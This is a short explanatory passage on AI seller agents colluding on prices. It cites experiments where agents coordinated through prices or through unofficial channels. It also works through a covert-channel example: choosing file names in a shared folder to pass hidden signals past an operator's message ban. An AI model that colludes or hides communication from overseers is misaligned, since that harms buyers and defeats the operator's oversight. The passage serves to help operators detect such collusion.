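An operator may not be able to prevent collusion by banning messages between sellers' agents. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment had no way to send messages, and they coordinated through the prices themselves. Fish and colleagues also cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

Agents can signal to each other through anything that one can change and another can observe. Suppose two agents share a folder, and one is allowed to create ten files a day. If it picks each file's name from a list of 100 ordinary-looking names, the ten names can carry about 66 bits of information. Telling the other agent whether to raise a price takes only one bit. In 2026, agents under test coordinated through a channel nobody had given them, so limits on the official channel did not limit their interaction.

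An operator can also limit changes to shared files and other resources, but ordinary work depends on some of those changes, and even one a day can carry a signal. To detect collusion among sellers, the operator therefore also has to look at the outcome, for example by comparing prices with costs, and that check isn't content-neutral.
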